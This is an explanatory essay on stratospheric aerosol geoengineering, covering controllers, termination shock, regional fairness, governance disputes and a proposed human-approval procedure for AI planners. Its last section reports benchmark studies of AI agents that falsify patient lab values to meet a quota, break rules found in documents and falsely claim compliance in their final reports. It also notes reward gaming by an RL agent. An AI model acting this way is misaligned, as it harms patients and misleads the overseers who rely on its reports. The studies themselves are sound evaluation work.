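The controller set the amount of sulphur dioxide injected at four latitudes, 30° and 15° north and south. Each simulated year it started from a forecast of the haze needed and then corrected it. For the global average, the correction was:

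extra haze = 0.028 × (this year's error + the sum of all errors so far)

Haze is measured in optical depth, and one unit cools the model's planet by about 5.3°C. If the planet is 0.2°C too warm this year and its errors so far add up to 0.5°C, the controller adds 0.028 × (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.02 units, which cools the planet by roughly 0.1°C. Because the controller also responds to the accumulated error, it keeps adding haze for as long as even a small error persists.

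The simulation ran from 2020 to 2099 with very high greenhouse gas emissions. Without injections, the planet warmed by almost 0.6°C a decade, or about 4.7°C in all. The injections typically kept the three measures within 0.19, 0.06 and 0.04°C of their 2020 values. In the last year, this took 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the average haze was about 2.6 times as thick as the peak in a simulation of the 1991 Pinatubo eruption.

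The corrections mattered because part of the forecast was wrong. Kravitz and colleagues had based it on ten-year test runs, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much, so the forecast greatly overestimated the sulphur needed in the south. The controller cut the dose as the temperatures came in.

Several things the controller wasn't targeting also changed. Haze can't cool polar regions in winter, when there is no sunlight to reflect, so the controller reached the right annual average by making summers too cold and leaving winters too warm. September Arctic sea ice grew beyond its 2020 extent, whereas without injections it disappeared by about 2050. Global rainfall fell below its 2020 level but stayed above its pre-industrial level. The researchers had only one run, so they couldn't show that regional changes were more than chance.

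Later experiments ran each scenario several times to average out chance weather. Brody and colleagues ran each one ten times, using the same controller but more moderate emissions. Besides the drop in rainfall already described, they found that the deep ocean kept warming while the surface temperature held steady. Starting the programme ten years later required about 20 percent more sulphur dioxide a year, even after the surface had cooled to the same temperature, because the oceans had stored extra heat during the delay. The surface climates of the two programmes differed little, at least over the 25 years simulated after the later start.

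### What happens when the injections stop

By 2099, the 2017 programme was almost exactly on target and was masking 4.7°C of warming. An equation from Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, helps explain what would follow if it ended:

C dT/dt = S(1 − α) − (a + bT) + F

S is incoming sunlight and α is the share the planet reflects, so S(1 − α) is the heat it absorbs. The term a + bT is the heat it radiates to space, F is the extra heating from greenhouse gases, and C is the heat capacity of the climate system. During the programme, the haze keeps α high enough to offset F. When flights stop, the droplets fall out and α returns to its natural value. F remains, and it has grown for as long as people kept emitting. The planet now absorbs more heat than it radiates, which causes termination shock, a rapid warming that continues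 until bT has risen enough to restore the balance.

A rough calculation shows what the severity of the warming depends on. It assumes that the haze thins with a time constant of one year and the surface responds with a time constant of eight years. It leaves out new emissions and the deep ocean, which would slow the last part of the warming.

| Years after the change | Sudden stop, 1°C masked | Sudden stop, 4.7°C masked | Even phase-out over 50 years, 4.7°C masked |
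|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04°C | 0.2°C | 0.01°C |
| 2 | 0.1°C | 0.6°C | 0.02°C |
| 5 | 0.4°C | 1.8°C | 0.1°C |
| 10 | 0.7°C | 3.2°C | 0.4°C |

In the worst case, the planet warms more than five times as fast as in the same scenario without injections. Masking less warming reduces the shock in proportion. Phasing the programme out slowly spreads the same total warming over a longer period, which gives farmers and wildlife more time to adjust.

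Being able to resume cooling after an interruption matters just as much. In the worst case, the planet warms by only 0.06°C in the six months after a sudden stop, so spare aircraft and a second operator could prevent most of the harm from an accident or an attack. The actual warming would be somewhat higher because a new haze layer takes time to build up. A war or political ban that grounded the aircraft for ten years would be far more serious.

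Restarting after a long break would bring its own problems. Quan and colleagues found that when cooling begins after the planet has already warmed, their best strategy starts with about 50% more haze than it needs later. McGraw and Polvani warn that building up the haze very rapidly could cool the land faster than the oceans, and that the temporary temperature contrast could disrupt rainfall.

### One global temperature, several regional climates

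Operators can reach the same global temperature by injecting at different latitudes. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) compares five strategies in one climate model, all starting in 2035 and aiming for 1.0°C of warming. Three inject at a pair of latitudes (15°, 30° or 60°), one injects only at the equator, and one uses the multi-latitude controller. Earlier work on these simulations found that injecting nearer the equator reduces tropical rain more for each degree of tropical cooling.

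A classifier was trained to identify the injection strategy from a year of climate data. Using global temperature alone, it did no better than chance could explain, as expected, since every strategy holds that temperature fixed. Using regional and global temperature, rainfall and sea ice together, it was right up to 87 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The strategies became reliably distinguishable only after 8 to 14 years of injections, so people in a region that got one of the worse strategies might wait a decade for evidence of it.

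A better target can narrow this choice. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed all the oceans in an atmospheric model by 4°C and had an optimizer cool them in five latitude bands. One version had to restore the average temperature over land. The other also had to restore the geographic pattern of land temperature, so places that were too hot could no longer offset places that were too cold.

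Both cooling programmes removed over 90 percent of the warming on land. The first concentrated its cooling on the equator, where it replaced the excess rain with a shortage of about the same size. The second spread the cooling out and brought rainfall, evaporation and humidity close to their original levels, although its score included none of the three.

That result is encouraging but probably too optimistic for aerosols. In earlier simulations of multi-latitude injection, holding the three temperature measures didn't restore rainfall, and researchers had to target it directly. The optimizer in the newer study imposed cooling directly on the sea surface. The simulation had no droplets or added CO2, so it lacked both causes of drying described above.

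### An AI controller and the places it is scored on

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed letting a learning agent control the injection. It would choose how much to inject in each of 73 latitude bands, instead of at four latitudes, and its reward would depend on the worst-affected place on the model's grid. Their reason, given in the workshop abstract, was that careless injection had severely damaged the climates of regions such as India and West Africa in simulations.

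A full climate model is too slow for the many trials such an agent needs, so the plan was to train the agent on a neural network that imitates the model. The paper appeared in a workshop's "Ideas Track" and reported no trained policy. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, cites it as an initial attempt and labels planetary control a long-term application with uncertain impact.

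Scoring the worst place protects people whom an average would overlook, but it can also leave most people worse off. Suppose three regions have equal areas, and a delta holds 80 percent of the people, a plain 19 percent and a group of islands 1 percent. The numbers show how far each plan moves a region's climate from the one its people want, so lower is better:

| Plan | Delta | Plain | Islands | Worst place | Average by area | Average by population |
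|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Each rule leads to a different plan. The worst-place rule leads to plan 2, which harms everyone, though not disastrously. Averaging by area leads to plan 3, at the expense of the delta, where most people live. Weighting by population leads to plan 1 and gives almost no weight to the islands. It would also give no weight to Antarctica, although melting ice there raises the sea around every coast.

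The worst-place rule also has a practical weakness. On a grid with thousands of squares, the worst one in a given year may simply have had bad weather, or the model may simulate it badly. An agent could then adjust the whole planet's haze in response to an error in one square.

Quan and colleagues later trained a working agent in a simplified global climate model. CO2 doubled at once, and every month the agent set the haze in seven latitude bands. Its monthly reward was:

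r = −√[(ΔT/ΔT₂ₓ)² + (ΔW/ΔW₂ₓ)²]

ΔT is the average size of the temperature errors across latitudes, and ΔW is the same measure for rainfall minus evaporation. Dividing them by ΔT₂ₓ and ΔW₂ₓ, their values with doubled CO2 and no haze, puts them on a common scale. Halving both errors raises the reward from −1.41 to −0.71.

After 34 practice runs of 30 years each, the agent's total reward had risen from −400 to −99, compared with −124 for the best constant, uniform haze. The agent did better than that haze on both temperature and water, but still left the tropics slightly too cold and the poles too warm. Quan and colleagues think the agent may have got a higher reward by accepting some warming at the poles.

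This reward would not address the worry behind the 2019 proposal because it averages the climate around each circle of latitude before measuring the error. Extra rain in India could therefore cancel out a drought in West Africa in the score. An agent could also game the reward by suppressing the climate's natural variability, so the researchers scored five-year averages. The agent still suppressed that variability slightly in one of the three tasks.

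The study shows that such an agent can learn, but nobody has directly compared it with the controllers researchers already use, so it is unknown whether it would do better. The simulated haze also stayed exactly where the agent put it, while real winds would carry it away.

### Too few controls and the wrong model

Adding a target helps only if the controls can reach it. Four injection rates can hold at most four independent quantities exactly on target, and often fewer, since aircraft can't inject a negative amount. According to Quan and colleagues, no feedback controller of the usual kind had yet held more than three climate objectives at once. A programme with more targets than controls has to compromise between them, and the weights in its score determine who bears the remaining error.

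Dubey and colleagues varied the number of controls. With only three ocean bands, the optimizer still removed about three quarters of the warming on land, but rainfall over land ended up no closer to normal than with no intervention. Seven bands restored temperature much better than five but barely improved rainfall further. Splitting the five bands into thirty patches gave worse results on every measure, perhaps because a good combination was harder to find, so there is reason to be cautious about 73 bands.

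Adding more injection controls won't correct some side effects. No pattern of haze takes CO2 out of the sea, so a penalty for ocean acidity would lower every injection plan's score by about the same amount and wouldn't change the choice among them. The penalty would matter only if the planner could also cut emissions.

Errors in the model are harder to deal with. Dubey and colleagues tested the plan from their first model in two others, both built partly or wholly with machine learning. The plan left about 14 percent of the squared error in rainfall in the original model, but 50 and 56 percent in the other two. It still did better than cooling every band equally, but most of its apparent precision was specific to the first model. When the optimizer designed a plan in each model separately, two of the plans cooled the band at 45° north the most and the third cooled it the least. Dubey and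 colleagues also cite a study in which two versions of the same climate model produced substantially different injection strategies for the same goals.

Clouds account for much of the uncertainty about rain. In one of McGraw and Polvani's set-ups, the haze increased tropical rainfall instead of reducing it. That set-up produces too much cloud heating compared with satellite data, so they trust the others more, but none of them matched the observations closely. An optimizer that used the wrong set-up would choose its doses to correct an increase in rainfall when the haze was actually reducing it, or the reverse.

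Feedback can correct a cooling programme's mistakes only if somebody measures the affected quantity and the controller targets it, and only as fast as evidence arrives. It worked for the Southern Ocean because the controller was tracking temperature. Regional rainfall varies so much from year to year that a controller might react to random variation for years before a real trend became clear.

None of the scores described here counts the warming that would follow a sudden stop. Designers could limit the masked warming to, say, 1°C, which by the rough calculation above would mean 0.7°C of warming in the decade after a stop. A programme could stay within that limit for long only if emissions fell, because each further tonne of CO2 adds to the warming that the programme has to mask.

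## Deciding who may approve a planetary intervention

Building a controller that can hold the planet at any temperature wouldn't give engineers the right to choose the temperature. Every choice leaves some people better off and others worse off. Solar geoengineering is a useful test case because governments, scientists and campaigners are already arguing about who may decide.

### Gains for most, losses for some

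Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification*, found that most countries' economies did better with cooling than without it. Poor countries tended to gain the most, and only a few countries lost. Emissions also rose, which could cause harm that the study didn't count.

Cooling the planet may also change who faces health risks. *This technology could alter the entire planet* describes a malaria study in which 100 million more people across West Africa were at risk in one simulated future with cooling. Mohammed Mofizur Rahman, a climate and health scientist who worked on the study, called this "redistributing the risk from one place to another".

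Suppose a cooling programme changes the yearly income of five countries, and the four that gain can compensate the one that loses:

| Country | Change without compensation | Change if the gainers pay E $25bn |
|---|---|---|
| A | +$40bn | +$29.5bn |
| B | +$30bn | +$22.1bn |
| C | +$20bn | +$14.7bn |
| D | +$5bn | +$3.7bn |
| E | −$25bn | 0 |

Total income rises by $70bn, so the programme passes a standard cost-benefit test even if nobody pays E anything. It also wins a majority vote, four to one. If everyone must consent, it is blocked unless E receives at least $25bn. E could hold out for far more, because the others together still gain at any payment below $95bn.

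The table does not show which rule is right. It also depends on the assumptions that money can make up for the loss and that E accepts somebody else's estimate of it. A family that loses a child to malaria would probably reject the first, and a government that distrusts the model would reject the second.

### Who could act without permission

A powerful enough government could act without the vote. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. It would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft, which limits it to ten states. Only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition from other countries.

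Money is a weaker barrier. Horton and colleagues estimate the direct cost at tens of billions of dollars a year, which major economies could afford, and perhaps the largest companies or richest individuals could too. But governments could close the airfields a private fleet would need. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

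More people could carry out smaller schemes. According to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, modified aircraft could carry out a lower-altitude programme over the polar regions. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (2019), suggested that private groups might use many small balloons. But if each balloon carried 10 kilograms, releasing a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would take 100 million launches. Governments would surely notice so many launches, and based on the 2017 simulation by Kravitz and colleagues, the sulphur dioxide would cool the planet by only about a tenth of a degree.

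Horton and colleagues look for precedents in three Cold War disputes, over research in Antarctica, nuclear tests in the atmosphere and experiments in space. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties on all three between 1959 and 1967, so rivals can agree to limit what they do to a shared environment. The test ban, though, came only after years of explosions had spread fallout around the world.

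### The case for non-use

*Solar Geoengineering* (2022), the article behind the campaign for a non-use agreement, argues that the present international system can't govern planetary cooling inclusively and justly. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement initiative asks governments for five commitments: no public funding to develop the technology, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment, and no support for making it a policy option in international bodies. More than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed by January 2026, according to the initiative's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*.

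Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a law professor, and colleagues restated the case against cooling the planet in November 2026, just after the UN climate conference in Antalya ended without agreement on its main decision. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises their article. Wewerinke-Singh accepts that the most serious argument for cooling is that people may need it to limit the harm of passing 1.5°C. She replies that cooling would hide the warming without treating its cause and make it easier to go on emitting. She adds that later generations would be bound to continue the cooling without having had a say in it.

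Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues also reject the usual call for more research. They think the hardest questions are who should control the planet's temperature, for whose benefit, and what the people harmed by it could do, none of which can be answered by modelling droplets better. They distinguish taking part from deciding. A country with a seat on a research panel can explain its objections, but it can't stop the programme.

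### The case for supervised research

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) is also sceptical of cooling. In a May 2026 working paper, it said that current evidence doesn't support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change and that the technology isn't ready for use. But UNEP added that "precaution does not mean paralysis", and would allow limited research under globally coordinated oversight. De Richter (2026) reproduced the findings in *UNEP: Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification*.

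The British research agency ARIA is spending £56.8 million to find out whether cooling the planet could ever be feasible, safe and governable. *Who decides?* (ARIA, 2026) argues that a state or a private actor may one day go ahead regardless of what everyone else thinks. Trish Lavery, who led ARIA-funded work on future scenarios, says that even a country opposed to cooling "might want to know what it means if it's done to you".

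Some African scientists make a similar argument. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, Portia Adade Williams, who studies science policy, warns that without research, African countries may lack the knowledge or representation they need when they face decisions about cooling. Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist in Ghana, objects to UNEP's headline claim that the evidence "does not support" cooling as viable. He thinks there is too little evidence to justify using it, but that this doesn't show it can't work. If the public concludes that it can't, he expects African research to lose its funding while richer countries carry on.

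Researchers in richer countries already dominate the field. UNEP's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) reports that institutions in high-income countries receive more than 98 percent of its funding, and that private donors are expected to provide nearly half of future support. Ending public funding could therefore give private donors even more influence, unless governments also restricted private work.

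The two sides agree that cooling should not start now and that ordinary climate science should be allowed. They disagree mainly about outdoor experiments and public money for developing the technology. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (November'2025)* (2025) summarises a newspaper survey of about 300 climate scientists, in which 54 percent favoured more research or limited field trials of stratospheric aerosols. Only 6 percent supported using them as climate policy, and 75 percent warned that geoengineering could undermine ambitious emission cuts.

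### Two baselines for precaution

Each side also claims to be the cautious one. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety* (2025) notes the irony that scientists first proposed geoengineering as a precaution.

*Precaution Means Non-Use*, a reply to UNEP that Wewerinke-Singh led for the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, describes how the precautionary principle should work. Scientists first assess the possible harms and how uncertain they are. Decision makers then weigh the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, aiming to reduce risk to an acceptable level. If serious risks remain, they may prohibit the activity without full proof that it is harmful.

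The cost of not acting seems to include the damage from warming. The reply is that the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions and can't justify a second intervention in the climate. The disagreement is partly about the baseline, because cooling adds risk to a world that cuts its emissions quickly but might reduce risk in a world that stays above 1.5°C for decades.

Supporters of non-use have a good reason not to treat the hotter baseline as fixed, because the promise of cooling could weaken the effort to cut emissions. But the planet is already close to 1.5°C of warming, and each year without rapid cuts will make a comparison that assumes them look less realistic. A fair assessment would show both baselines.

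### What a small experiment can show

Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist who worked with Wewerinke-Singh, says only full-scale deployment could show what cooling does to the climate and ecosystems, and that by then people would already be living with the results. ETC Group made the same argument to diplomats in its *Briefing for UNEA6 Delegates on Solar Radiation Modification* (2024).

A rough calculation supports them on rainfall. Suppose a region's yearly rainfall varies with a standard deviation of 15 percent, and a full programme lowers the average by 5 percent. After n years, chance still leaves an uncertainty of about 15/√n percent in the measured average. For the drop to be twice that size, the programme has to run for:

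n = (2 × 15 / 5)² = 36 years

A test at a tenth of the strength would lower rainfall by 0.5 percent, and by the same formula, scientists would need 3,600 years to detect the change. The real wait would be longer, because this estimate assumes that they know the earlier average exactly and that nothing else is changing the rain.

But the calculation also weakens the claim that deployment would reveal the effects. A 15 percent drop would be detectable after 4 years, but a 5 percent drop would take decades to confirm, even at full strength. Farmers could lose a good deal of their harvest long before anyone could prove the cause.

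Small experiments can answer other questions, such as how quickly droplets clump together or how their surfaces affect ozone, and modellers can then use the measurements. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the politics of geoengineering, notes that for some regions, some models project that cooling would bring more rain and others less. Experiments could reduce the part of this difference that comes from how models represent physical processes, but not the rest, which comes from natural variability.

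Cloud brightening, which would spray sea salt into low ocean clouds, may be easier to test in stages because its direct effect is local. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026) reports that Doherty and colleagues have laid out a path from theory to tests large enough to matter for the climate. A local test still wouldn't show how brightening many regions at once would shift rainfall elsewhere.

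Small experiments can therefore give people good reasons to reject a plan, for instance if the particles destroy more ozone than expected, but they can't show that a plan is safe for every region. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* raises the concern that better models could do harm if people trusted them too much.

Opponents also fear that research builds momentum towards use, but this isn't inevitable. Harvard researchers planned a small balloon experiment, SCoPEx, in northern Sweden but cancelled it after opposition led by the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people. The first flight would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles.

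### Treaties, votes and court opinions

No treaty deals with solar geoengineering as a whole. The UN's *Brief of the Scientific Advisory Board* says there is no comprehensive international framework for researching or using it, and suggests a global review.

In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until it has an adequate scientific basis. They exempted small studies in controlled settings. Campaigners call the decision a de facto moratorium, but it isn't legally binding. The United States, one of the two countries that could probably act alone, has never joined the convention.

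The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, is stricter and bans dumping anything that isn't on a short list of exceptions. Its members agreed in 2008 that nobody should fertilise the ocean to absorb carbon except for legitimate research, and in 2013 they adopted a binding amendment that most of them haven't ratified. The protocol covers only what people put into the sea, so it doesn't govern stratospheric particles, but it could be a model for rules that do.

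Countries have twice proposed resolutions on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly, and Lazard notes that neither passed. According to *Precaution Means Non-Use*, Pacific island states blocked a permissive text at the 2024 session, and Mexico has announced a ban on experiments. *From moratorium to mandate*, by the Centre for Future Generations, reports that African states have called for non-use three times since 2023. The centre, a European think tank, wants any moratorium on deployment to exempt research. In April 2026, the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026).

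Three international courts have recently given opinions on climate change that the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement initiative cites in its favour:

| Court | What the initiative takes from its opinion |
|---|---|
| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, 2024 | States can breach their duty to protect the sea if they fail to take proper account of serious risks |
| International Court of Justice, 2025 | All states have a duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and precaution is a guiding principle |
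| Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025 | In environmental cases, the burden of proof can shift to those who create the risk |

These courts answered questions about climate change in general. The argument that their answers apply to cooling is the initiative's own, and a government could reply that the duty to prevent harm also covers harm from warming. Advisory opinions carry great weight, but they don't bind states the way a judgment between two countries does.

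The burden of proof may matter more than any other point of law here, because whichever side bears it will probably lose. The rainfall calculation suggests that developers can't show in advance that cooling is safe for each region. To show that it harms them, the exposed countries may need decades of data from a programme that is already running.

### Three simulated negotiations

ARIA paid for a test of how governments might handle such a decision. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds and colleagues ran three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and limits.

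None of the three groups of players reached agreement on how to govern stratospheric aerosols. Strategic rivalry and national sovereignty drove the talks, not concern about the climate. Players used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments. They often overlooked the people representing science, especially early on. Misinformation also made agreement harder, and countries that couldn't produce or check evidence couldn't negotiate on equal terms.

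A role-play with thirty-five people can't show what real governments would do. The organisers also modelled the setting on today's rivalries and gave players limits they wouldn't cross, which made deadlock more likely. Even so, the result fits the failed talks at the UN Environment Assembly. It also somewhat supports the claim that cooling is ungovernable, and a supporter of research funded the work.

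ARIA is more hopeful, concluding that shared research principles and better monitoring could be a starting point for cooperation. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), a related set of scenarios for 2036, suggests that independent monitoring is useful whatever a country thinks of cooling. Supporters of non-use could accept monitoring too, because nobody can enforce a ban without knowing who is putting what into the atmosphere.

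### People with a stake in the answer

Some advocates of research or use could profit from it. According to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Solar geoengineering for profit*, investors including Lowercarbon Capital agreed in 2025 to put $60 million into Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company. Stardust has since published its own voluntary code of conduct. A company can learn a lot by writing such a code, but it can change the code when following it becomes expensive.

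On 3 December 2026, Kushnir and three co-authors argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools any decision about cooling would need. One of the co-authors, Amyad Spector, co-founded Stardust, which develops such particles and stands to gain if governments accept the argument. The argument may still be right, since nearly everyone in the debate wants better measurement.

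Luke Iseman's start-up, Make Sunsets, has released sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". In Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, Iseman points out that nobody asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change, and says "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". He is right that emitters never obtained anyone's consent, but that doesn't mean a farmer who didn't agree to the warming has agreed to his remedy.

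Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private October summit of more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders from six continents. Attending such a meeting doesn't authorise anyone to consent for a country.

### A procedure for an AI's plan

The procedure below extends these people's arguments to AI planners, which none of them were writing about. It assumes that the AI proposes a plan and people decide whether to carry it out.

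The planner's operators would first publish the expected effects on every country, using more than one baseline and several models. They would mark where the models disagree about the direction of a change, and list the effects the planner's score leaves out. They would also publish plans that scored almost as well, because one of them might spread the losses more fairly. Anyone who supplied the models, particles or aircraft would declare a financial interest.

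ARIA's simulations suggest that publishing all this wouldn't be enough for countries that can't check it. The operators would therefore pay for analysts whom those countries choose, and let those analysts rerun the planner with different assumptions.

Giving every country a veto would block almost any plan. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of them all agreeing would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 percent. Supporters of non-use may think this is right, but blocking a plan that would have protected people from extreme heat can also leave them with losses they never accepted.

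A narrower rule would give a veto to any country that would lose more than a set share of its harvest or drinking water, according to a credible model, and would require approval from a large majority of the other countries. But a government's vote may not represent the people most at risk. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for free, prior and informed consent, and *Precaution Means Non-Use* stresses that a consultation that governments can ignore isn't consent. Indigenous communities facing severe losses would need their own veto.

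As with any limit, the planner could keep many countries' losses just below the threshold. In the five-country example, a planner that needs only three votes could shift further losses onto D and E. A separate body should therefore check the finished plan with models the planner hasn't used, and add up the losses just below the threshold.

The governments that approve a plan should also pay for its harm, since software can't owe anyone money. Before the programme starts, they could contribute to a fund in proportion to their expected gains. The fund could pay whenever rainfall drops below an agreed level, whatever the cause, as some crop insurance does. If victims had to prove that the programme caused a drought, many would wait decades for compensation.

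Such a fund would pay for more harm than the programme causes. Suppose a region has a severe drought once every ten years without cooling and once every seven years with it. Over 70 years, the fund would pay for all ten droughts, although the programme caused only three of them. If paying for all ten would leave those who gain from the cooling no better off, the case for the programme was probably weak.

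The right to stop the programme has to change as the programme masks more warming. While it masks very little, any country with a veto could ground the aircraft at once. Later, a sudden halt could do more harm than the programme itself, so the same countries would instead have the right to begin a phase-out at a rate published in advance. Approval could also expire every ten years, and the phase-out would start automatically unless countries renewed their approval.

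Each renewal review should compare continued deployment with the phase-out rather than with a sudden stop, which would make any programme look necessary. Reviewers would also check whether emissions were falling, because the experts behind the 2036 scenarios consistently combined defensible deployment with faster emission cuts. The AI planner shouldn't supply the evidence for these reviews or control the aircraft, since a system scored on temperature would get a lower score whenever people chose to stop.

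This procedure would bind only the governments that joined it. If Horton and colleagues are right that the United States and China could each act alone, a small country's veto would hold only as long as both chose to respect it.

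## Testing an AI agent and limiting how hard it pursues the target

Before letting an AI agent draw up a planetary plan, a government would want to know how the agent behaves when its target conflicts with something else people value. Brooks argued that a clever program would understand the trouble it was causing, and Russell replied that understanding alone wouldn't stop it. Three recent sets of experiments test how language-model agents handle such conflicts. None involves a whole planet, though one is about ecological decisions.

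### Ecological decisions under pressure

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, gave language models 40 operational decisions. Each offered at least one choice that benefits everyone and at least one that brings a short-term gain but causes lasting harm. They counted how often a model picked the harmful choice in the 22 decisions where the harm would be irreversible, and they repeated every decision at six levels of pressure.

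They began with a small open model, Qwen3-30B, and three copies that they had trained further on documents about the shared interests of people, nature and AI systems. Some of these documents were World Bank project evaluations rewritten as stories about decisions. The table shows how often three of the four versions chose irreversible harm:

| Pressure | Original model | Lightest extra training | Heaviest extra training |
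|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mention of a performance measure | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One metric as the sole objective | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat of decommissioning | 14% | 0% | 5% |
| Order to ignore side effects | 64% | 0% | 23% |
| Maximum pressure | 77% | 5% | 32% |

Making one metric the sole objective led the original model to choose irreversible harm in only 2 of the 22 decisions. The order to ignore side effects raised that to 14. In these runs the model had to choose almost at once. When it could first reason in writing, it did worse, with 4 harmful choices under no pressure and 20 under maximum pressure. (About half of the written answers ran past the length limit, so the researchers had to force a choice.)

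The most heavily trained copy was the least reliable of the three, and Northen and Wang don't know why.

They also scored 21 models that companies offer online, using a weighted average of the failure rates at the six levels. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored zero. Seven models, including those two, scored 23 percent or less, and the worst scored 93 percent. Eleven of the 21 gave a usable rating of their own concern for people and nature, and six of those made choices that contradicted their rating.

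The exact scores are uncertain. Northen and Wang ran each model only once, and updating a software library lowered the original Qwen model's average from 25 to about 20 percent. Claude models helped write the scenarios, which may have favoured the two Claude models at the top. Outsiders can't check this because the researchers keep the scenarios secret so that nobody can train models on them.

For planetary planning, the bigger limitation is that every main scenario had a choice in which nobody lost. Northen and Wang also wrote 64 scenarios in which helping people, nature or the AI system can hurt one of the others. The most reliable copy failed by their criteria in 31 percent of these, even with no pressure. That rate may reflect the available options more than the model, but planetary decisions are much more like this second set.

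### Rules that stand in the way

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that carry out work instead of picking from a list. Its 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in health care, give an agent files, software tools, rules to follow and a performance measure. In the commanded version, the user says the agent must achieve a certain result, while in the rewarded version, the user only mentions what depends on that result.

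In one test scenario, an agent is ordered to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. Only 30 qualify, and another 25 have a lab result just above the cut-off. An agent running on the model Minimax-M2.7 decided, with no evidence, that the 25 results were probably typing errors, and overwrote them with lower numbers so that the patients would qualify.

Li and colleagues revised the study in 2026 to cover 12 newer models and used four language models to judge the runs. The rate of serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 percent. Wording made a small difference. Where both versions ran properly, agents broke the rules in 34 percent of the commanded runs and 29 percent of the runs that were only rewarded.

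When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, they recognised between 61 and 96 percent as unethical, depending on the model, so much of this behaviour didn't come from ignorance. This supports Russell's side of the argument with Brooks, at least for these models. Not every model behaves this way, since Claude Opus 4.7 worked under the same pressure without a serious violation.

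The agent's role also mattered. In two scenarios that required almost the same statistical check, the models manipulated the data in 67 percent of runs when preparing a journal article but in less than 5 percent when preparing a grant renewal. A planner that behaves well as a "climate adviser" might therefore behave differently as a "carbon market manager".

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested what happens when nobody is watching and the software keeps pushing the agent to finish. They built 97 scenarios in seven imaginary organisations, including a health system and a university. In each one, the agent can fully complete its task only by breaking a rule. The rule appears either in the user's request or in an internal document that the agent has to read. In half of these runs, the software told the agent not to stop until the work was done and sent up to six reminders.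 The average violation rates for 12 open models were:

| Where the rule appears | No push to finish | Push to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure to finish broke a rule from a document, the rule's text had already appeared on their screen 98 percent of the time. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a second signature. It noted that the emergency payment route was only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, then used it anyway. When the user stated the signature rule directly, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

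People who rely on an agent's own reports may not learn of a violation. Among 178 violations that occurred only when the agent was pushed to finish, the agent falsely claimed compliance in 60 final reports and admitted the violation in 67. In most of the others, it described the action without saying that the action broke a rule.

An AI pursuing a planetary goal would probably find its limits on forest loss or hunger in treaties and long policy documents, and the tested agents broke rules most often when the rules were in documents like these. Repeating the limits in the request itself would be an easy precaution.

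### What the results can show about a planet

Most of the tested models are no longer the newest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have replaced the models that Li and colleagues tested, and Anthropic has replaced the two Claude models that did best on the ecological decisions. Lee and colleagues' open models are more recent, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and the Qwen 3.8 models all came out in 2026, but their study included no closed models. So none of these rates was measured on the strongest systems available in December 2026.

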